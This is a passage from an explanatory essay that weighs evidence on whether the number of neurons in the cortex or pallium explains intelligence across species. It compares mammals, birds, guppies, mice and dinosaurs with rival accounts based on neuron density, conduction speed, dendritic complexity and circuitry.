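| Capuchin monkey | 1.1 billion |
| Greater kudu (an antelope) | 793 million |
| Blesbok (an antelope) | 549 million |
| Lion | 545 million |
| Dog | 528 million |
| Raccoon | 438 million |
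| Domestic pig | 293 million |
| Brown bear | 251 million |

The giraffe ranks above the capuchin, a monkey that cracks nuts with stones, by cortical neuron number. The kudu ranks well above the lion and the dog, although Kazu and colleagues contrast the complex hunting of carnivores with the grazing of most hoofed mammals. Giraffes and antelopes may be cleverer than people assume, but these rankings are evidence against the theory if the more plausible ones are taken as support.

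A high cortical neuron count may partly reflect functions other than problem-solving. Raccoons have many cortical neurons for their brain size, which fits their reputation as problem-solvers. But Sarah Benson-Amram, who studies animal problem-solving, cautioned in Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles* that raccoons are also very dexterous, and an enlarged brain area for touch might explain the extra neurons.

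### Shared ancestry and body size

Shared ancestry also complicates statistical comparisons between species. If five species of ape have many neurons and solve many puzzles, they are not five independent confirmations of a link, because all five may have inherited both traits from one ancestor. Phylogenetic correction allows for this by giving less weight to similarities between close relatives.

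According to Caspar and colleagues, the only study to combine this correction with neuron counts measured entirely by experiment is a 2022 study of birds by Daniel Sol and colleagues. Herculano-Houzel's 2017 paper did not use the correction, and a 2024 analysis by Barron and Mourmourakis estimated many of its neuron numbers by methods that Caspar and colleagues consider unsound. Sol's study covered 111 species, the largest sample of neuron counts in any one study at the time, according to CREAF (2022), a Catalan research centre. It compared the number of neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex, with how often each species had found new ways of feeding in the wild.

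Bird species with more pallial neurons innovated more. This is the best evidence that neuron number matters, but it does not favour absolute number alone, because both absolute and relative measures predicted innovation. According to the CREAF summary, innovative birds have accumulated extra neurons mainly in the pallium, which also makes their brains large for their bodies. Relative brain size, the measure Herculano-Houzel wanted to replace, may therefore predict innovation in birds because it partly reflects neuron number. The study covers only innovation in birds, not other behaviours or other classes of animals.

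Caspar and colleagues also object that neuron number varies with body size. Using Herculano-Houzel's own data and allowing for ancestry, they found that body mass accounts for 78% to 82% of the variation in forebrain neuron number among mammals and about 90% among primates. The figure is 60% for birds overall and about 88% for parrots and songbirds. They suggest that larger bodies need more neurons, perhaps for sensing and movement.

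Cortical neuron number tends to rise with body size, particularly among primates, which makes a simple correlation between neuron number and ability hard to interpret. If large primates do better on a test, the cause could be their neurons, their size or another trait that goes with size, such as a longer life. To separate these, researchers would have to include body mass in the same analysis or compare species of similar size with different numbers of neurons.

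This does not show that bodies determine neuron numbers, or that the neurons of large animals only run their bodies. Even 90% leaves room for big differences when species range from tiny to enormous. A human has about twice as many cortical neurons as a gorilla but not much more than half its body mass. A capuchin has more cortical neurons than a capybara, which weighs over ten times as much. Elephants also rank far above people in body size but not in cortical neuron number.

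### Differences within a species

Comparing members of one species avoids many of these problems. Researchers in Stockholm bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies, and after five generations the two groups' brains differed in mass by about 15%. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues counted the neurons of 53 females from these lines in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (2019). The large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons overall and a similar percentage more in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain. In earlier experiments, large-brained fish had done better at learning numbers and mazes, choosing mates, avoiding predators and adjusting when a learned rule was reversed. Their eyesight was no sharper, so better vision does not explain the results.

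Guppies bred for bigger brains had more neurons and performed better. Because the researchers controlled the breeding, this is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of wild species. But the whole brain grew, with little change in its proportions. The extra neurons came with more tissue, and probably with more connections, any of which could have improved performance, so the experiment cannot show that the neurons were the reason.

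Studying mice could separate the effects of brain size and neuron number on cognitive ability, because the two are only loosely related in mice. In *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015) studied 19 male mice of the genetically varied Swiss strain. The number of cortical neurons ranged from 7.3 million to 12.9 million. Mice with more neurons tended to have smaller cells, so their brains were not necessarily larger.

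In 2020 Kleber Neves and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, looked for a link between neuron number and behavioural performance in Swiss mice and, according to Caspar and colleagues, found none. If the mice in that study varied as much as the earlier 19 mice, they differed from each other far more than the two groups of guppies did, which makes the result harder to dismiss. A defender of the theory can reply that a human cortex has about 1,600 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and that a difference of less than twofold may be too small to affect behaviour. This reply would preserve the comparison between species, but it would also mean that modest differences in neuron number predict little about ability. In people, studies that estimate neuron number from brain anatomy find a moderate link with cognitive performance, but the link differs markedly between men and women.

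### *Tyrannosaurus rex*

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel applied the theory to dinosaurs, whose behaviour no one can observe. She argued that *Tyrannosaurus rex* and other large theropods, the group from which birds descend, had as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys and apes, and probably had similar cognitive abilities. Her argument relies on estimating brain size from the shape of the skull cavity, neuron number from brain size and an assumed neuronal density, and cognitive ability from neuron number.

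In 2024, Caspar and colleagues disputed all three steps. Crocodile brains do not fill their skull cavities, and the same was probably true of many dinosaurs, so estimates of brain size based on the cavity can be too high. Neuron density is a guess, because no one can count neurons in a fossil. They also considered the link between neuron number and ability too loose to support claims about behaviour.

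Thomas Jensen and colleagues criticized this reply in 2025. According to Caspar and colleagues, Jensen's team considers forebrain neuron number the best available brain-based guide to the abilities of living birds and mammals, and objects to using cold-blooded crocodiles as a model for dinosaurs. Jensen's team relies on the endothermic brain hypothesis, the idea that warm-blooded animals need so much food that they evolved larger brains, denser neurons and better mental simulation to find it.

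Caspar and colleagues replied that, in the fossil record, some theropods kept small, simple brains through about 150 million years in which they were probably warm-blooded. Most other extinct groups that show signs of warm-bloodedness also lack markedly enlarged brains. Cold-blooded animals can also have densely packed neurons. Marhounová and colleagues found that guppy brains have about twice the neuronal density of the most densely packed bird brains.

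Both teams nevertheless agree that no one can estimate dinosaur neuron numbers reliably enough to infer how intelligent the animals were. Even a reliable number would not show how intelligent *Tyrannosaurus* was, because it was enormous, and larger species of living birds and mammals generally have more forebrain neurons. If it had between one and two billion, it would have had about as many as both a capuchin monkey and a giraffe.

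## Accounts that put more weight on how neurons work and connect

A capuchin monkey and a giraffe have broadly similar numbers of cortical neurons, but the monkey's fit into a much smaller cortex. In *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence* (2016), Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, neuroscientists at the University of Bremen, argue that this difference matters because intelligence depends on how fast cortical neurons exchange signals as well as on how many there are. Thompson (2016) reprinted the paper's conclusions on his blog.

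Like Herculano-Houzel, they reject brain size and the encephalization quotient as explanations of intelligence, and they think humans have more cortical neurons than any other mammal. They also know of no physical feature that makes the human brain different in kind, except perhaps Broca's area, a region involved in speech. But they do not think neuron number alone can explain why primates are more intelligent than elephants and whales.

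### Information processing capacity

In Dicke and Roth's account, the number of cortical neurons, how densely they are packed, the distance between them, and the speed at which their axons (output fibres) conduct signals together determine information processing capacity. They equate this capacity with general intelligence, which they understand largely as the efficiency of working memory.

The number of neurons limits how much the cortex can do at once. The other factors affect how long a signal takes to get from one neuron to another. This time is the distance divided by the conduction speed, plus a short delay at the synapse that varies little among mammals. For example, a signal moving at 10 metres per second would take 10 milliseconds to travel 10 cm. Halving the distance or doubling the speed would save 5 milliseconds, so a task that needs ten such steps in a row would finish 50 milliseconds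 sooner.

Density and distance are one factor, because neurons that are packed more tightly are closer together. But distance shrinks only with the cube root of density, so neurons must be eight times as dense to be half as far apart. Conduction speed depends on the thickness of the axon and of its myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates it. Thicker fibres also take up more space, which pushes neurons apart.

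Dicke and Roth rank humans first, then the great apes, then the monkeys, with elephants and whales much lower. Most of the figures behind their ranking come from measurements that Herbert Haug published in 1987.

| Species | Cortical neurons, Dicke and Roth | Cortical neurons, Herculano-Houzel and collaborators | Neurons per cubic millimetre of grey matter | Cortical thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
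| Human | 15 billion | 16.3 billion | 25,000 to 30,000 | 3 to 5 mm |
| Gorilla | 4.3 billion | 8 to 9 billion (estimate) | 25,000 to 30,000 | 3 to 5 mm |
| Capuchin monkey | 0.7 billion | 1.1 billion | – | – |
| African elephant | 11 billion | 5.6 billion | 6,000 to 7,000 | 1.9 mm |
| Whales | 10.5 billion (false killer whale) | 3.2 billion (minke whale) | 6,000 to 7,000 | 1.2 to 1.6 mm |

Dicke and Roth estimate that an elephant has more than twice as many cortical neurons as a gorilla. *Evolution of the brain and intelligence* (2005) put humans only marginally ahead of whales and elephants in cortical neuron number. Dicke and Roth therefore needed another factor to explain humans' greater intelligence. They proposed that signals travel slowly in the brains of elephants and whales because the cortex is thin, its neurons are sparse and their myelin is thin.

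The lower counts remove most of that problem, because they place the elephant and the minke whale below the great apes on number alone. Dicke and Roth's own measurements also point to lower counts. They measured the false killer whale's cortical surface at 7,400 square centimetres. Multiplying that by the thickness and density in the table gives about 5 to 8 billion neurons, well below 10.5 billion.

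The two accounts still differ on monkeys. Capuchins and macaques have fewer cortical neurons than the elephant or the minke whale, yet Dicke and Roth consider them more intelligent than either. If they are right, faster signals could explain the difference. But the ranking rests largely on expert judgement. Dicke and Roth also combine their factors without a formula, which makes it easy to adjust a species' estimated capacity to match its reputation for intelligence.

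Conduction speed does little to explain why humans differ from chimpanzees. Dicke and Roth wrote in Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* that thicker insulation makes signals faster in the human brain than in other species. But *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* measured axons in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. It reported that axon diameter, and with it conduction speed, rises slightly from macaques to chimpanzees but not from chimpanzees to humans. Since the human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, signals between its hemispheres should take longer.

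Dicke and Roth also cite a model by Michel Hofman in which the best possible brain would be about 3,500 cubic centimetres, more than twice the size of a human brain. In that model, people would gain from more neurons, but only up to a point.

Dicke and Roth suggest that grammatical language may be the only human trait that differs in more than degree from those of other animals. They date it to between 80,000 and 160,000 years ago, when the first archaeological signs of symbolic culture appear, and think it greatly amplified an intelligence that had been closer to that of the great apes. Language required changes to the vocal tract and new connections between Broca's area and Wernicke's area, a language region further back in the brain. Herculano-Houzel also thinks that people needed culture to make use of their neurons. But the amplifier Dicke and Roth propose depends partly on new connections,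 which a neuron count doesn't measure.

### Birds

Crows and parrots have tiny, dense brains, which makes them a good test of both accounts. Dicke and Roth expected them to have several hundred million pallial neurons. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, counted neurons in 28 bird species with the isotropic fractionator and found more than that. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), they reported that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

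In *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, Lewis (2016) gives neuron counts of 227 million to 3.14 billion for parrots and 136 million to 2.17 billion for songbirds, the group that includes crows. She describes these as pallial counts, but they are totals for the whole brain. In the pallium alone, a raven has about 1.2 billion neurons and a blue-and-yellow macaw about 1.9 billion. A raven's brain weighs about 14 g but has as many pallial neurons as a capuchin's.

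However, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) describes a study in which young ravens took an adapted version of a test battery designed for primates. By four months of age, they performed much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tasks about quantities, causes, communication and learning from others, though they struggled with some other tasks.

A raven has only about a seventh as many pallial neurons as a great ape has cortical neurons. If number alone determined ability, ravens should perform like capuchins. Dicke and Roth can explain why ravens do better, because signals have less far to travel in a small, dense brain. Chappell also suggests that small, tightly packed neurons may let birds process information faster, though both explanations rely on speeds inferred from anatomy.

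The tests may also be too coarse to distinguish animals with one billion neurons from animals with eight. In 2014 Mayer and colleagues gave capuchins, bonobos and chimpanzees a choice between an intact string attached to food and a broken one, and found no difference between the monkeys and the apes. This could mean that capuchins are nearly as capable as apes, as Dicke and Roth believe, or that the task is easy for both.

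Pigeons provide better evidence that neuron number matters. Their forebrain has a pattern of connections similar to that of monkeys and cats, but only about a seventeenth as many pallial neurons as a raven's. But Scarf and colleagues found in 2011 that pigeons could match primates on a test of numerical competence. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* quotes a suggestion by researchers who compared apes, crows and pigeons that extra neurons may make learning faster and more flexible, and so make abstract skills easier to acquire. On this view, testing whether an animal can eventually solve a problem would miss much of what its neurons contribute.

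It is also unclear whether a billion bird neurons are equivalent to a billion primate neurons. Dicke and Roth note that the nidopallium, the region birds use for planning and control, is built very differently from the mammalian cortex. Birds might need more neurons than mammals for the same computation because they lack mammals' long-range pyramidal neurons, or they might need fewer because their neurons are grouped in clusters. According to EarthSky (2016), Herculano-Houzel herself acknowledged that the link between neuron number and intelligence was not yet firmly established.

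A study of how well animals tell quantities apart favours neuron density over neuron number. Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, combined 49 experiments on 672 animals from 33 species of birds and mammals. They estimated each species' Weber fraction, the smallest proportional difference between two quantities that an animal can reliably distinguish. An animal with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can tell 10 items from 12, while one with a Weber fraction of 0.5 can only tell 10 from 15 or more.

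After allowing for shared ancestry, Bryer and colleagues found that cortical neuronal density and general cognitive ability were the strongest predictors of precision. Species with denser neurons were more precise. Neuronal density in the cerebellum also predicted precision, though not among primates alone. They did not list cortical neuron number even among the weaker predictors.

The comparison is not fair, though. Bryer and colleagues had measured neuron counts for only 12 species. For the other primates they calculated neuron number from brain mass, so in those species it adds no information beyond brain mass, and density was missing altogether. They also tested each predictor separately. Birds have both dense neurons and good precision, and some other bird trait could account for part of the result.

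Writers on AI have used neuron counts in birds to ask whether more neurons mean more intelligence regardless of brain design. In 2019 the research group AI Impacts asked people to read anonymized descriptions of how four species behave in the wild. One bird and one primate had similar numbers of neurons, and the other bird and primate had about twice as many. Readers judged the pair with more neurons to be more intelligent overall. This suggests that neuron number predicts intelligence across different brain designs, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only four species and relies on readers' impressions. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence*, called Dicke and Roth's paper the best review he could find on the subject, and he later asked why intelligence should depend on neuron number at all.

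### Differences between neurons

Neurons are noisy, and a large group of them can represent a signal more accurately than a small one. In *Encoding performance of cortical neurons*, Revah, Wolf and colleagues (2026) modelled such groups and tested the predictions on real neurons. Accuracy depended on the number of cells, but also on their size and on how long fluctuations in the background noise last. Two groups with the same number of neurons can therefore carry different amounts of information.

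Single neurons may also differ in how much they can compute. A pyramidal neuron, the main type in the cortex, receives thousands of inputs on its dendrites, the branches that carry signals towards the cell body. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues compared human and rat neurons in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, which appeared in PNAS in 2026 under a different title. They trained artificial neural networks to predict when each of 24 detailed computer models of neurons would fire, given its inputs. The harder a neuron was to imitate, the more complex they considered it.

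Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the researchers' data page, gives the formula for their index, which simplifies to:

Complexity = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

AUC measures how well the artificial network distinguishes moments when the neuron fires from moments when it does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A neuron has a complexity of 0.5 if the network imitates it with an AUC of 0.99, and a complexity of 1 if the AUC is 0.9.

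Human neurons were harder to imitate, and the researchers attribute this to the cells' richly branched dendrites and electrical properties. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's press release on AlphaGalileo, *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, described human neurons as more complex than those of other mammals, which a comparison with rats cannot establish. Humans also have hundreds of times as many cortical neurons as rats, so comparing the two species cannot show whether number or complexity matters more. Researchers would need to measure neurons from apes, elephants and whales to find that out. If a neuron's complexity comes from large dendrites, some of those animals may have complex neurons too.

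According to *What single neurons can tell us*, a commentary on human neurons and intelligence, people have more robust dendritic networks than chimpanzees. Compared with those of other primates, pyramidal neurons in the human prefrontal cortex also have disproportionately many spines, the small projections that receive most of their inputs. Even if the human cortex has only twice as many neurons as a gorilla's, it may therefore have more than twice the computing power.

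These findings do not fit easily with Dicke and Roth's emphasis on density. *Of mice and men* reports about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre in the human temporal cortex and 137,600 in the mouse's. Human neurons are therefore about 1.7 times as far apart, but they have more dendritic branches and form more complex networks. Neurons with large dendrites need room, so a cortex cannot maximize both density and the complexity of each cell. Birds seem to have the smallest and most densely packed neurons, while humans have larger ones.

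Studies of differences among people conflict in a similar way. In *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (2018), Natalia Goriounova and colleagues examined living cortical tissue that surgeons had removed from patients who had also taken IQ tests. They reported that patients with higher scores had larger, more complex dendrites and neurons whose electrical impulses rose faster. In *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter* (2018), Erhan Genç and colleagues used brain scans to estimate the density and branching of dendrites from the way water moves through the cortex. They linked higher scores to larger brains but sparser dendrites, and found the same pattern in an independent sample.

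Both results could be true, because Goriounova's team measured individual cells and Genç's team measured the tissue as a whole. A hypothetical cubic millimetre of tissue with 30,000 neurons and 9 mm of dendrite per neuron contains 270 metres of dendrite. One with 25,000 neurons and 10 mm each contains only 250 metres, even though its neurons are larger.

Their explanations are harder to reconcile. Goriounova's team thinks that extended dendrites help neurons handle information, while Genç's thinks that a sparse, orderly network is faster and more efficient. Goriounova's team also studied surgical patients, whereas Genç's studied volunteers. According to the commentary on Goriounova's study, the properties of single neurons explain only a minority of the variation in IQ scores.

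### Circuits, bodies and ecology

Some critics doubt that any total, whether of neurons or computing power, explains much about cognition. Barron and Mourmourakis (2024) argue that correlations between neuron number and ability are noisy and weaken as researchers include more distantly related animals. They think the way networks are built is what matters. Adding a layer, adding a pathway and rearranging connections can change what a network can do in different ways, even if the number of neurons barely changes.

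Parrots have an unusual circuit of this kind. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* describes an enlarged midbrain nucleus that connects the forebrain with the cerebellum. Songbirds lack this enlargement, though their pallial neurons are about as numerous and as dense as those of parrots. Parrots also have 1.6 pallial neurons for every cerebellar one, compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. A ranking by number of pallial neurons would place a parrot and a crow close together, although the difference in circuitry does not by itself show that either is more intelligent.

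Barton and Barrett (2025) make a more basic objection. They regard intelligence as something an animal does with its whole body in a particular environment, and they reject the division researchers often make between cognition, the senses that supply its input and the body that carries out its result. If intelligence involves the whole body, it makes little sense to exclude the elephant's cerebellar neurons from its intelligence on the grounds that they may control its trunk.

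A 2015 experiment by Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues is a problem for both the neuron-number theory and this objection. They gave puzzle boxes containing food to carnivores from 39 species. Bears did best, opening the box in 69% of trials, ahead of the raccoon family at 54%. But the one brown bear whose neurons researchers have counted had far fewer in its cortex than a raccoon. Brain size relative to body size predicted success, but social complexity and manual dexterity, the obvious bodily explanation, did not.

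Someone who defends the neuron-number theory can accept that circuits matter and still hold that the number of neurons limits what circuits can do. More neurons allow a brain to have more or larger circuits, and could improve memory, attention and learning together. Herculano-Houzel's claim is about capability, so an animal with many neurons might still do badly on a test that does not suit its senses or habits.

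The strongest argument for the importance of neuron number comes from comparing humans with the other great apes. Humans and gorillas have about the same neuron density, and signals between the hemispheres travel no faster in humans than in chimpanzees. Of the factors Dicke and Roth consider, humans clearly stand out only in neuron number, and they do so even by the lowest estimate for humans. Dendrites and wiring may explain much of the remaining difference, but researchers have measured them in far fewer species.
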